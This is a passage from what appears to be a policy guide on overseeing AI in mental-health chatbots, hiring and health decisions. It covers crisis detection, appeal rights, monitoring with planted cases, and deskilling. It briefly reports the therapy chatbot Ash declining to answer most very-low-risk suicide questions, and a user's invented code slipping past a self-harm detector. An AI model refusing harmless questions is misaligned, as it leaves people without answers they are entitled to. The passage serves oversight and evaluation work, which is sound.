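*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that excluded anyone with recent suicidal thoughts. Over two weeks, ten of the 125 users triggered an alert, and none of the ten needed a call.

A detector's accuracy also depends on what counts as a crisis. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) classed a conversation as risky if even one clinician saw a risk to the user or others in any part of it. A vendor that required clinicians to agree would probably report different figures for the same software. Buyers should ask who judged the test conversations and whether the vendor left out the ambiguous ones.

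Even a system that understood every message perfectly couldn't tell what a user will do. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* notes that chatbots handle very high and very low suicide risk adequately but fail at intermediate levels. Established clinical scales also predict poorly, and in one pooled estimate only 5.5% of their positive results were correct. Staff should therefore never treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a user is safe.

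### Staff, nights and response times

In the example, an alert arrives every 41 minutes on average. If reading each flagged conversation takes ten minutes and each real crisis takes another hour, handling the week's alerts takes about 86 hours, or two to three full-time jobs. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more staff, about five people working 35 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness.

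One person on duty isn't quite enough, either, so a second has to be on call. The first would be busy about half the time, and if crises arrive evenly, there is roughly a one in four chance that the detector flags another real one during an hour-long call.

Staff who work from 8 am to 7.30 pm on weekdays cover about a third of the week, so around 30 of the 45 detected crises would begin when nobody is on duty. A small service can pay an outside crisis line to take its alerts. If it can't, the chatbot should tell users that nobody will call before morning and give them a number that someone answers at night. Closing the chatbot overnight protects the organisation more than the user, who can open ChatGPT instead.

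The service also needs separate response times for reading an alert and contacting the user. In Graupensperger's pilot, clinicians read every alert within two hours. Two hours was reasonable for users without recent suicidal thoughts but would be far too slow for someone who has just described a plan to kill herself.

### When the person doesn't answer

Counsellors who respond quickly to a chatbot's alert may still not reach the person. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a test of handover from a chatbot called Sona to counsellors. For the second phase, the researchers recruited 650 US adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. Over 30 days, 172 of them triggered 284 alerts, mostly by reporting thoughts of death or self-harm on a questionnaire. The researchers could calculate the response time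 for 91 alerts, and for these a counsellor first tried to make contact after 11.5 minutes on average.

The counsellors reached only 73 of the 172 people (42%), but at least 55 of the other 99 kept talking to Sona after their first alert day. A chatbot can therefore stay in contact with someone staff can't reach, and could at least ask them again whether they are safe and whether someone may call. Glasner and colleagues suggest studying such prompts.

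The most serious case shows how much can go wrong after a detector works. One person triggered an alert at the start, and counsellors tried phone, email and text without success. By the study's measures, this alert had been delivered and followed up correctly. A month later the person triggered another alert, ignored the call but answered a text, and described current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. The counsellor contacted the county crisis service, and police made a welfare check, during which the person denied intending to die.

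In this phase, 28 of the 98 successful contacts were by text message, so a service should offer texts as well as calls. It should also tell users clearly that a person may contact them, because some participants were surprised to hear from a human even though they remembered the notice in the app. One suggested a separate sign-up page saying "we might call you". The service could also use that page to ask users for an emergency contact and their therapist, if they have one. Of the people the counsellors reached, 60% were already getting mental health care, and their own clinician may be a better person to call than the police.

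The Sona design has two limitations. The detector checked each conversation only after it had ended, so the user might have closed the app before the alert went out. Counsellors worked around the clock on weekdays but not at weekends. The researchers could schedule the questionnaire for weekdays, but 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend.

### Therabot and later review

The best-known evidence that a generative chatbot can relieve symptoms comes from a trial in which people read every reply the chatbot sent. In 2025 Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to a waiting list or to Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that depression scores fell by 6.1 points in four weeks with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting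 list. Researchers usually consider a five-point fall meaningful to a patient, so the average user improved noticeably, although some of that improvement would have happened without Therabot. Anxiety and worries about weight also fell more with Therabot. Participants said they trusted it about as much as a human professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

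Staff checked Therabot's messages after it had sent them. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct a reply, such as when it gave inappropriate medical advice. The 106 users sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 in all, so staff intervened about once per 1,000 messages. If reading each exchange took 20 seconds, staff would have spent around 150 hours on it, or more than five hours per intervention, which no large service could afford.

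The trial therefore supports Therabot under close supervision, and can't show how users would have fared without that supervision. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, it also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis. The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is easy to outperform because people on it know they are getting nothing yet.

Software can select which conversations people review. Researchers used an AI model to screen 20,000 conversations with the chatbot Ash for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Clinicians then read those that the model had flagged but Ash's live detector had not, and confirmed 80 missed cases. In 77 of them, the chatbot had still offered crisis resources, so its replies mostly made up for the detector's misses. But offering a phone number is a low standard, and apart from a random sample, clinicians read only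 conversations that the model had flagged. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and the live detector didn't flag later messages written only in that code.

Automated reviewers are also better at spotting a user in danger than at spotting a bad reply. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested one on 100 conversations that clinicians had invented. It found every user who hinted at self-harm, but only 74% of the cases in which the chatbot responded badly to such a user. Tessa's failure was a bad reply. Clinicians should therefore also read some unflagged conversations every week, and the service should tell users beforehand that they will.

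### Therapy laws and chatbot laws

Some American states restrict who or what may provide therapy, while others let chatbots talk to people in distress but require disclosure and a plan for crises.

| Law | What it mainly does | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | Makes mental health chatbots disclose that they are AI, and limits advertising and the sale of users' data | May 2025 |
| Nevada AB 406 | Bars companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental health care | July 2025 |
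| Illinois HB 1806 | Reserves therapy for licensed professionals | August 2025 |
| New York's AI companion law | Requires a protocol for suicidal users and regular reminders that the companion isn't human | November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Requires similar protections for companion chatbots, and lets injured users sue | January 2026 |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Requires disclosure, crisis protocols and annual reports | Draft rules set for January 2027 |

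Illinois has the strictest rules. Professionals there may use AI for paperwork and other support, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions independently. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. A commercial version of Therabot would probably be illegal there even if staff read every reply, because the software would still be talking to the client. The maker of an app that offers only "wellness" can more easily argue that the app isn't therapy, even if people use it in the same way.

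Colorado deals with psychotherapy in a separate bill, HB 26-1195, so a therapist there who wants to use AI with clients needs to check both that bill and the chatbot act. The act also bans chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. The Colorado Department of Law's draft rules of August 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would have regulators consider whether an operator tries to prevent chatbot names that include words such as "therapist" or "doctor".

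The same draft would require operators to report what share of their crisis referrals went to people who were actually at risk. In the example above, where every alert leads to a referral, that share is 18%. An operator could raise it to 44% by choosing the strictest detector, but would then miss twice as many crises. Fortunately, the draft also asks how operators find the cases their protocols miss. It asks whether and when a person reviews a case, but operators could apparently answer "never".

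The draft's definition of a public chatbot excludes tools that only a company's own staff can use, so these duties would not apply to most coaching chatbots for employees. The draft also exempts simple menu- and rule-based chatbots, but only if they can't hold a conversation about suicide or self-harm. A hospital that upgrades its booking assistant to a general language model could lose that exemption without noticing.

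### Restriction and the shortage of care

The case for restricting chatbots is strong for people at high risk. Someone in a crisis is less able to judge advice and may trust a chatbot as much as a clinician. States require human therapists to be trained and licensed before they treat patients. The trials that found benefits mostly excluded people at high risk, and hardly any services record the harm they cause.

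But many people have no therapist to turn to. Stamatis and colleagues cite estimates that 137 million Americans live in areas short of mental health professionals, and that median waits for psychiatric services run from 43 to 67 days. A law against therapy apps doesn't stop these people from confiding in a general chatbot, which could be worse. On test questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 6.2% of replies from the therapy app Ash were potentially harmful, compared with 18% to 52% for six general models.

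That comparison comes largely from Ash's own maker, and it left out any extra safeguards in the general chatbots' consumer apps. Some of Ash's safety also comes from declining to answer, which isn't much help to someone with a harmless question. On questions about suicide that clinicians considered very low-risk, Ash gave a direct answer 5% of the time, while OpenAI's three GPT-5 models always did.

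Illinois's rule seems too broad for mild anxiety or low mood, where a properly supervised chatbot may be better than months of waiting. A state could allow chatbots for these conditions if the provider shows trial results for the people it serves, has staff ready to take over from the chatbot, and reports the crises the chatbot missed. For people with suicidal thoughts or psychosis, a licensed professional should stay in charge until trials include such patients.

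A chatbot can help scarce clinicians support many more conversations, but the service still needs staff to handle the alerts. In the example, 10,000 conversations require 86 hours of work on alerts, far less time than therapists would need to hold those conversations themselves. An organisation that closes its helpline to fund a chatbot may have nobody left to take the handovers.

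## Notice, explanation and appeal

Unlike someone using a chatbot, a rejected job applicant or a patient refused treatment may not know that software played any part in the decision, and it's hard to challenge a decision without knowing how it was made. The organisation should tell people before it uses the system. If the decision goes against them, it should give them a specific reason, the data used, a way to correct those data and a review by someone who can change the result.

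Colorado's adopted rules set deadlines for most of these steps. They are a useful model for organisations elsewhere, and for Colorado employers while the court order pauses enforcement.

### Notice before use

A Colorado deployer can meet this duty with a prominent public notice that it uses the technology and instructions for learning more, as Zweifel-Keegan explains. California requires a more detailed notice, which the business must give people before or when it collects their data. It must explain which kinds of information affect the output, whether the output is the only factor, what the human does and what happens to people who opt out.

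An employer could put most of this in the job advert: "Software compares your CV with the five requirements above and suggests an order for reading applications. A recruiter reads the first 60 applications and another 20 chosen at random, and decides whom to interview." If the employer can't write the second sentence, it still needs to decide what its recruiter will do.

Notice alone does little to protect applicants, because someone who needs a job will usually apply anyway. Applicants depend more on what the employer tells them after a rejection.

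### Reasons that people can use

Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's draft rules, gives a good example of how detail makes an explanation useful. An applicant who learns that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but if she learns that it found four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve, she can check the record, the requirement and the conclusion.

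The same contrast applies to a refused treatment. These invented examples show what each kind of reason lets a person do:

| Decision | Useless reason | Usable reason | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected job application | "We considered your employment information and chose other candidates." | "The software found 4 months of payroll experience in your CV, and we asked for 12. You ranked 31st of 87, and we interviewed ten." | "I also ran the payroll for two years as an office manager." |
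| Refused nursing-home care | "Further care is not medically necessary, based on your health information." | "We pay while you need daily skilled care. A note from 3 March says you can walk to the bathroom and manage your medicines alone. We have no later notes." | "I fell on 5 March and can't walk alone. Here is my therapist's note." |

The usable reasons include a fact and the standard the organisation compared it with. The patient's reasons also include the date of the evidence, so she can point out what has happened since.

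The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft set a lower standard. It rejected a reference to "internal standards or policies" as too vague, but accepted "credit score and length of employment" and even "health condition information", which would tell the patient almost nothing. The draft had sample wording for schools, landlords, lenders, insurers and employers, but none for health care.

Other parts of the draft were more demanding. If a score was a main reason for a decision, the deployer had to disclose the score and the data behind it. It also had to name any factor that led to automatic denial. If an applicant was rejected because her file was incomplete, the employer had to tell her what was missing.

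Reasons also have to be true. Thornhill separates the factors that produced a score from the organisation's reasons for acting on it, and the payroll applicant needs both. The missing months lowered her score, but she was turned down because the employer interviewed only ten people. Correcting her record might move her from 31st to 20th, which still wouldn't get her an interview.

Under the August draft, a deployer that couldn't explain how its tool influenced a decision was breaking the law. A deployer can't solve this by asking a language model to write a plausible reason afterwards, since that reason may have nothing to do with why the applicant scored badly.

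### Colorado's deadlines

Staney gives the deadlines in the adopted rules:

| What the deployer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell the person about the decision and the tool's role in it | 30 days after the decision |
| Answer a request for more information | 15 days after the request |
| Confirm a request for human review | 10 days after the request |
| Finish the review and reply | 45 days after the request |

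These deadlines are slow for hiring. If an employer rejects an applicant on 1 March and takes all 30 days, the applicant hears on 31 March. If she asks for a review a week later, the employer has until 22 May to finish it. By then, someone else may have been doing the job for a month.

The August draft would have suspended the adverse outcome during the review "where possible". SIFMA objected that the act gives the state no authority to require this. An employer can mostly avoid the problem by sending reasons the day it chooses its shortlist and allowing a week for appeals before it makes an offer. For a patient already in a nursing home, the insurer should keep paying until the review is finished, because she could be harmed in the meantime.

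### Correcting the data

Employers in Colorado must let people correct facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores, according to Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026). This limit matters less if a correction leads to a new decision. The payroll applicant can't make the employer change her score of 41, but she can show that the four months recorded for her should be 28. Under the August draft, the employer then had to repeat the decision with the right figure and send her the result. If the data came from someone else and the employer had no documents to support them, her word was enough to show they were wrong.

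She first has to see the data. The state's October revision of the draft let people request their own scores and ranks as well as the inputs. Crenshaw objected that people could use scores to work out how a model operates, which would help fraudsters and competitors. That concern is reasonable for a fraud detector, but one applicant who learns that she scored 41 can work out very little about how a CV ranker operates.

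Crenshaw also opposed requiring deployers to list, within 15 days, every third party that holds relevant data they don't have. The Chamber wanted deployers to name only their direct supplier. This would be much easier for businesses, but an error at a data broker further up the supply chain could then also affect the applicant's next job application.

### Who conducts the review

The reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must consider the relevant evidence rather than default to the software's output. Staney reports that under the adopted rules, AI also "may not assist" in the review.

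The August draft described her position in more detail:

- wherever feasible, she did not make the original decision and is not a subordinate of the person who did
- she knows the subject well enough for the harm at stake
- her training covers accuracy and objectivity, the information the tool considered, and the subject itself
- senior managers can't steer her decision, and the organisation protects her from retaliation.

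Organisations should check such details against the adopted text, because the state revised the draft twice. For instance, the deadline for answering written requests for information was 10 business days in August and is now 15 days.

SIFMA argued that reviewers should need only competence and authority, not organisational separation. But a manager who reviews her own decision to reject someone has already made up her mind, and an assistant who disagrees with it has to tell the boss she was wrong. "Wherever feasible" would also exempt an office with only one manager, even though it could pay an outside HR adviser for an hour.

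The ban on AI help has a drawback, because AI findings with citations made reviewers more accurate in the test with court files, and a similar tool could help someone search a 600-page medical record. But incorrect AI output can also lead reviewers to abandon correct answers, as it did with some of Chanda's physicians. An appeal exists to get a judgement that doesn't depend on the software, so the slower review seems worth it.

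The complaint determines what the reviewer should examine. The August draft let the deployer fix malfunctioning software and rerun the decision, but it required a person to read the new evidence if the software had lacked information. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord's software recommends against renewing a tenant's lease because of past violations, but its data omit that an investigation had cleared her, so checking whether the software worked properly wouldn't help her.

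Another example, in which a shop's software refuses a customer a store card, is less convincing. The reviewer confirms that the software worked as intended and that her credit score was below the cut-off, and the review ends. The same check would not help the payroll applicant, because the software may have worked as designed when it ignored an office manager's payroll duties, so the reviewer has to read what the applicant sent.

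Afterwards, the reviewer should write to the applicant with the result, what she examined and her reasons. The August draft required reasons specific to the evidence, so a general description of how the tool works wouldn't do. It also listed what the deployer had to record:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and training
- when the review took place
- the evidence available to her, including anything the person sent
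- her access to the tool's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors
- whether she approved, modified or overrode the output, and why.

Employers must keep the records they need to show compliance for at least three years after the decision, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. SIFMA wanted existing business records to count. They should count if they contain the information needed to show compliance, but a recruiter's calendar and a status of "rejected" don't contain it.

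### When a deployer may refuse

People in Colorado have a right to human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the act doesn't define. The adopted rules spell out when a company can decline, as PYMNTS reports. The August draft had seven factors, none of them decisive:

- the type of review needed
- how much harm the decision does
- whether anyone can reverse it
- how useful it would be to review the evidence
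- the deployer's size and capacity
- the cost and technical feasibility
- the availability of qualified reviewers.

The draft required the deployer to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, the draft presumed that review was reasonable. The deployer could then refuse only if review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. The draft's examples concern housing. Urgent medical care would presumably count too, but it is less clear whether a job would.

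An employer would struggle to show that spending 45 minutes reviewing the payroll applicant's case was too much to ask. But once it has filled the job, it can argue that a review would be pointless. Sending notices late therefore gives an employer a better excuse for refusing a review, which is another reason for a regulator to check when the notices went out.

### California's choice and the right to contest in Europe

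Businesses covered by California's rules can either let people opt out of an automated decision or let them appeal to a person who can overturn it.

An opt-out helps people who can predict that the software will misjudge them, such as an applicant with a speech impairment who faces an automated interview. Most people can't predict this, so an appeal is usually more useful. An opt-out also requires a working alternative. If nobody reads the CVs of applicants who opted out until the job is filled, those applicants would have done better with the software. An employer can check for this by comparing interview rates between applicants who opted out and those who didn't.

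In hiring, the employer often has to offer neither. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, the requirement doesn't apply if the business uses the technology solely to assess whether someone can do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers assigning work and setting pay. The employer first judges whether its own tool qualifies, and a rejected applicant has little chance of proving otherwise. She can still ask how the tool processed her information, what output it produced and how the employer used it.

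Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, when an organisation bases a solely automated decision on a contract or explicit consent, people can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Colorado covers more decisions, because people there can request a review even if a human took part in the original decision. But European organisations can't refuse a review merely because it is commercially unreasonable, and they normally have one month to respond, extendable by two months for complex requests.

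| | Colorado | California | GDPR, Article 22(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human took part in the decision | Review still possible | No appeal if her involvement meets the state's test | No right to contest if her involvement was meaningful |
| Rejected job applicants | Covered | Often exempt | Covered |
| Main limit | Commercial reasonableness | The business may offer an opt-out instead | Applies only to solely automated decisions |

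A European court case also supports giving people specific reasons. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used the data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result could be enough, but providing a complex formula would not. For the payroll applicant, the explanation might be that 12 months of experience would have put her in ninth place.

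### The work behind 77 notices

In one of the August draft's examples, an employer's software picks 10 of 87 applicants for interviews, and the employer must send a notice to each of the other 77. Because the software uses a consumer report, the employer can put the information Colorado requires in the notice it must already send under federal credit reporting law.

If 10% of the 77 appeal, the employer has about eight reviews. If each review takes half an hour for the file and 15 minutes to write the reasons, the total is six hours. Reading all 77 CVs before rejecting anyone would take about four hours, at three minutes each.

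| Rejected applicants | Hours if 1% appeal | Hours if 10% appeal | Hours to read every rejected CV first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | Less than 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 3,990 | 30 | 299 | 200 |

Given these times, if more than one in 15 rejected applicants appeals, handling the appeals takes more work than reading every application. A small employer that expects many appeals should therefore consider having someone read every application from the start. If that review is independent and the employer keeps a record of it, the employer may also be able to rebut Colorado's presumption, and would then owe no appeals for those decisions.

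### How often people appeal and win

The best figures on appeals come from American health insurance and cover all denials, whether or not software was involved. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials Medicare Advantage plans issued for prior approval requests in 2023. The plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials. In the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces, people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims that year, and insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reconsidered. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for rejected job applicants.

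As with nH Predict, successful appeals are weak evidence about the denials that nobody appealed. Out of 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials, patients would appeal 117, winning about 96 and losing about 21, and would leave 883 unappealed. If every reversal corrected an error and every failed appeal was a correct denial, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 96 to 979. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because some patients win by sending a document that the insurer hadn't seen.

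People may have many reasons not to appeal a decision they disagree with. A patient may be too ill to write or not know that she can appeal. An applicant may worry that the employer will remember her as difficult, although the August draft banned retaliation. An organisation can even reduce its appeals by giving reasons too vague to dispute. Michigan's MIDAS system treated a failure to respond as a sign of fraud, and most of its findings were wrong.

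An organisation can learn more by phoning 50 people who didn't appeal than by counting appeals. It can ask them whether they understood the decision and knew they could challenge it. If a review finds that 20% of a random sample of unappealed decisions were wrong, a low appeal rate is a sign that the notices have failed.

### Whether review rights swamp small organisations

CCIA warned in July that each notice brings a right to request human review. It argued that if the duty covered routine operational decisions as well as rejections and dismissals, companies' staff would have to handle many trivial cases and would have less time for people who had suffered real harm. Under Colorado's act, a clinic with six staff has the same basic duties as a large hospital.

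The objection is reasonable for trivial decisions, since a regulator should want reviewers to spend their time on serious ones, but it is weaker for hiring. The work grows with the number of people an organisation turns down, so a small firm with 77 rejections faces about six hours of reviews, even at an appeal rate close to the one in Medicare Advantage. A company with 3,990 rejections could face 299 hours, but it also saved 200 hours by not reading those CVs. If it doesn't have time to review its mistakes, it probably shouldn't reject people without reading their CVs.

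Appeals could become more common because a chatbot can now write one in a minute. Many of these might be padded or repetitive, so reviewing each one could take longer than the estimated 45 minutes. A form with fields for the disputed fact and the evidence against it would help reviewers sort appeals without making it harder for people with a real complaint to appeal.

Small organisations have a better case when they lack qualified reviewers or can't trace data through several suppliers. A rural clinic with one doctor can't easily find another to review her decision. The commercial reasonableness test allows for this, but EPIC and its allies worry about this flexibility because they think the draft rules let deployers avoid responsibility. Neighbouring clinics could instead share an independent reviewer, so that patients get a second opinion without each clinic having to employ its own reviewer.

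## Monitoring after launch and deciding to stop

Appeals reveal only the errors that someone notices and contests. An organisation also has to look for errors itself for as long as it uses the system, and decide before launch which results would make it stop.

### What to measure

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes by group | A new gap between, say, men and women | Small groups vary by chance |
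| Complaints and appeals | Faults that nobody thought to test for | Most people never complain |
| Overrides | Where staff and the software disagree | A low rate has two opposite explanations |
| Time per review | Rushed decisions | Time in a queue can look like reading time |
| Software version and settings | A change by the vendor | The version number doesn't show what the change did |
| Who the system serves | New kinds of applicants or patients | Totals can stay the same while the mix changes |

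The last measure is easy to forget. If an employer tested a CV ranker on accountants and now uses it for drivers, the old test results don't apply, even though the software hasn't changed.

Time per review also depends on workload. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a four-month field study of airport staff who check X-ray images of bags. Detection fell during a session only when staff were going through many images per minute. An employer that sees reviewers getting careless should therefore check their caseload before scheduling more breaks.

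### Two explanations for a 2% override rate

Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 outputs and override 20 of them, or 2%.

| | Good system, attentive reviewer | Poor system, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Errors she corrects | 16 | 16 |
| Correct outputs she spoils | 4 | 4 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors left | 8 | 88 |

The second reviewer leaves 11 times as many errors, but a manager who looks only at overrides can't tell the two apart.

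Changes in the approval rate are just as ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 software developers who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The developers approved 30.1% of this code in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Over the same months, approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall.

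Yu and colleagues think the developers had probably got used to approving the agents' work. But the agents were updated during the study, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. The typical delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because code waited longer in the queue, so an organisation should time how long a reviewer has the file open rather than the delay.

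### Planting cases with known answers

A planted case is a test case mixed in with the real ones, for which the organisation already knows the right answer. If the organisation planted 30 errors, the attentive reviewer above would miss about 6 and the inattentive one about 25.

Many airports routinely test screeners by projecting a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and recording whether the screener spots it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners' scores predicted how well they did in covert tests, when people tried to carry real prohibited items past them. Reading a CV is a different task, but this is good evidence that planted cases can measure real performance.

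The planted cases should include correct outputs, because a reviewer who overrides every output would catch every error. The cases also have to look real. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the planted images to look unrealistic. If every planted CV uses the same template, reviewers will learn to recognise it.

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Planting errors in the cases reviewers check makes errors less rare, which probably keeps reviewers more alert. But it also means a yearly test will overstate how many errors they catch in the other months, so it is better to plant a few all the time.

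### What 30 planted cases can prove

If a reviewer's true miss rate is *p*, her chance of catching all 30 planted errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰. For a true miss rate of 9.5%, that chance is 5%. A perfect score therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that she misses fewer than about 10% of errors like these. After a perfect score, dividing 3 by the number of planted errors gives a good estimate of this upper limit.

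| Planted errors | Highest plausible miss rate after no misses | After one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

Thirty cases are enough to identify a reviewer who misses most errors, but not to rank two decent reviewers. At the airport, each screener had to see about 100 planted images for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the individual. By the formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images per screener, and reaching 0.9 would take about 390.

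Few organisations can plant that many errors. If 3% of the cases a recruiter sees are planted errors and she reviews 400 applications a month, she needs two and a half months to see 30. Pooling the team's results gives an answer sooner, but a good average can hide one bad reviewer.

A second person can also re-read a random sample of cases that have already passed review, but the sample may contain too few errors to estimate how often reviewers miss them. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) gives an example from stadium security. If guards catch 70% of 30 prohibited items, searching a tenth of the people who got through would find about one item. Re-reading is still worthwhile because it can find kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.

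### When real people are waiting

At three minutes each, 30 planted applications take 90 minutes that the reviewer could have spent on real ones. The employer should add that time to her schedule so that the test doesn't make applicants wait longer or cause her to rush through their applications.

A planted case must also have no effect outside the test. An invented applicant could take a real applicant's interview place, and an invented message about chest pain could send out an ambulance unnecessarily. The software should therefore tell the reviewer that the case was planted as soon as they have made a decision, and remove it from the queue. Similarly, airport screeners learn at once that a weapon was fictional, then have to check the real bag again without it.

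Hospitals should test with invented cases rather than copy the airports' use of real bags. If someone plants a false allergy in a real patient's record and fails to remove it, the patient could get the wrong treatment. Where minutes matter, as on a crisis line, the test should take place in a separate session, although people who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

Reviewers should know that some cases are planted, as the airport's screeners did, but not which ones. The results should lead first to training or a lighter caseload, particularly when they come from only 30 cases.

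### Whether people lose the skill to work without AI

An organisation that switches its AI off needs staff who can still do the work. The best-known evidence that staff may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. They compared examinations without AI from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after, when doctors used AI for some patients and not for others. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports the results:

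| Examinations without AI | Before the tool arrived | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Share that found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval: 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

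The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so that difference can't explain the fall. But the patients may have differed in unrecorded ways, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) add that a real loss of skill should also have reduced detection of advanced growths, but that detection rate didn't change. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes the finding as an early signal that needs further testing.

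Later studies haven't found the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

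The two studies measured slightly different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after the AI is gone. If so, patients would be most at risk just after a tool goes down.

A Japanese study is harder to fit with this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre with AI in only half its rooms, and detection without AI didn't decline. But a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study wasn't randomised, so the rooms without AI may simply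 have had more patients with cancer.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) includes a randomised experiment on a simpler task, in which 168 people answered reading comprehension questions with or without AI. Once the AI was removed, those who had used it solved 76% of the remaining questions, compared with 89% for the others. A drop this quick may reflect lower motivation more than lost skill.

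The Polish result is a good enough reason to check whether AI makes experienced doctors worse, although the colonoscopy studies don't establish that it does. A hospital would need about 800 examinations without AI in each period to reliably detect a fall from 28% to 22%. A smaller hospital could pool its data with others, or test its doctors on recorded examinations.

### Why a short pilot can mislead

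People change how they use a tool as they get to know it. Wang and Baiocchi therefore divide the effect of AI on decisions into parts:

- The **immediate effect** is the change when someone uses the AI for the first time.
- The **habituation effect** is the further change that comes from having used it before.
- The **skilling effect** is the difference that past use makes once the AI is gone.

The overall effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Suppose reviewers decide 80% of cases correctly without AI, 86% on their first day with it and 79% after six months, and nothing else has changed. The immediate effect is +6 percentage points, the habituation effect is −7, and the overall effect is −1. A two-week pilot would end before most of the decline, so it would show most of the initial gain.

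People's reliance on AI can rise or fall over time. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports an experiment in which more people went straight to the AI with each round instead of watching the relevant part of a video. When the AI began giving deceptive answers about short videos, the share who checked its answers against the video doubled, but only to 15.7%. By contrast, some studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that clinicians lost trust after seeing an AI make mistakes, even when it was performing as well as expected.

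Many pilots switch the AI on for randomly chosen cases, so the same person works both with and without it. If using AI makes that person worse at working without it, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect, the comparison will exaggerate the benefit. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead, so that some always have the AI, some never do, some start later and some stop early. An employer with a dozen recruiters can't measure these effects precisely, but it can repeat the pilot's planted cases after three and six months.

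### Rules for stopping

Suppose a group of clinics uses software to sort patients' messages. Nurses read the urgent pile within an hour and the routine pile within two days. Before launch, its ethics committee could set these thresholds:

| What happens | Investigate within a day | Suspend at once |
|---|---|---|
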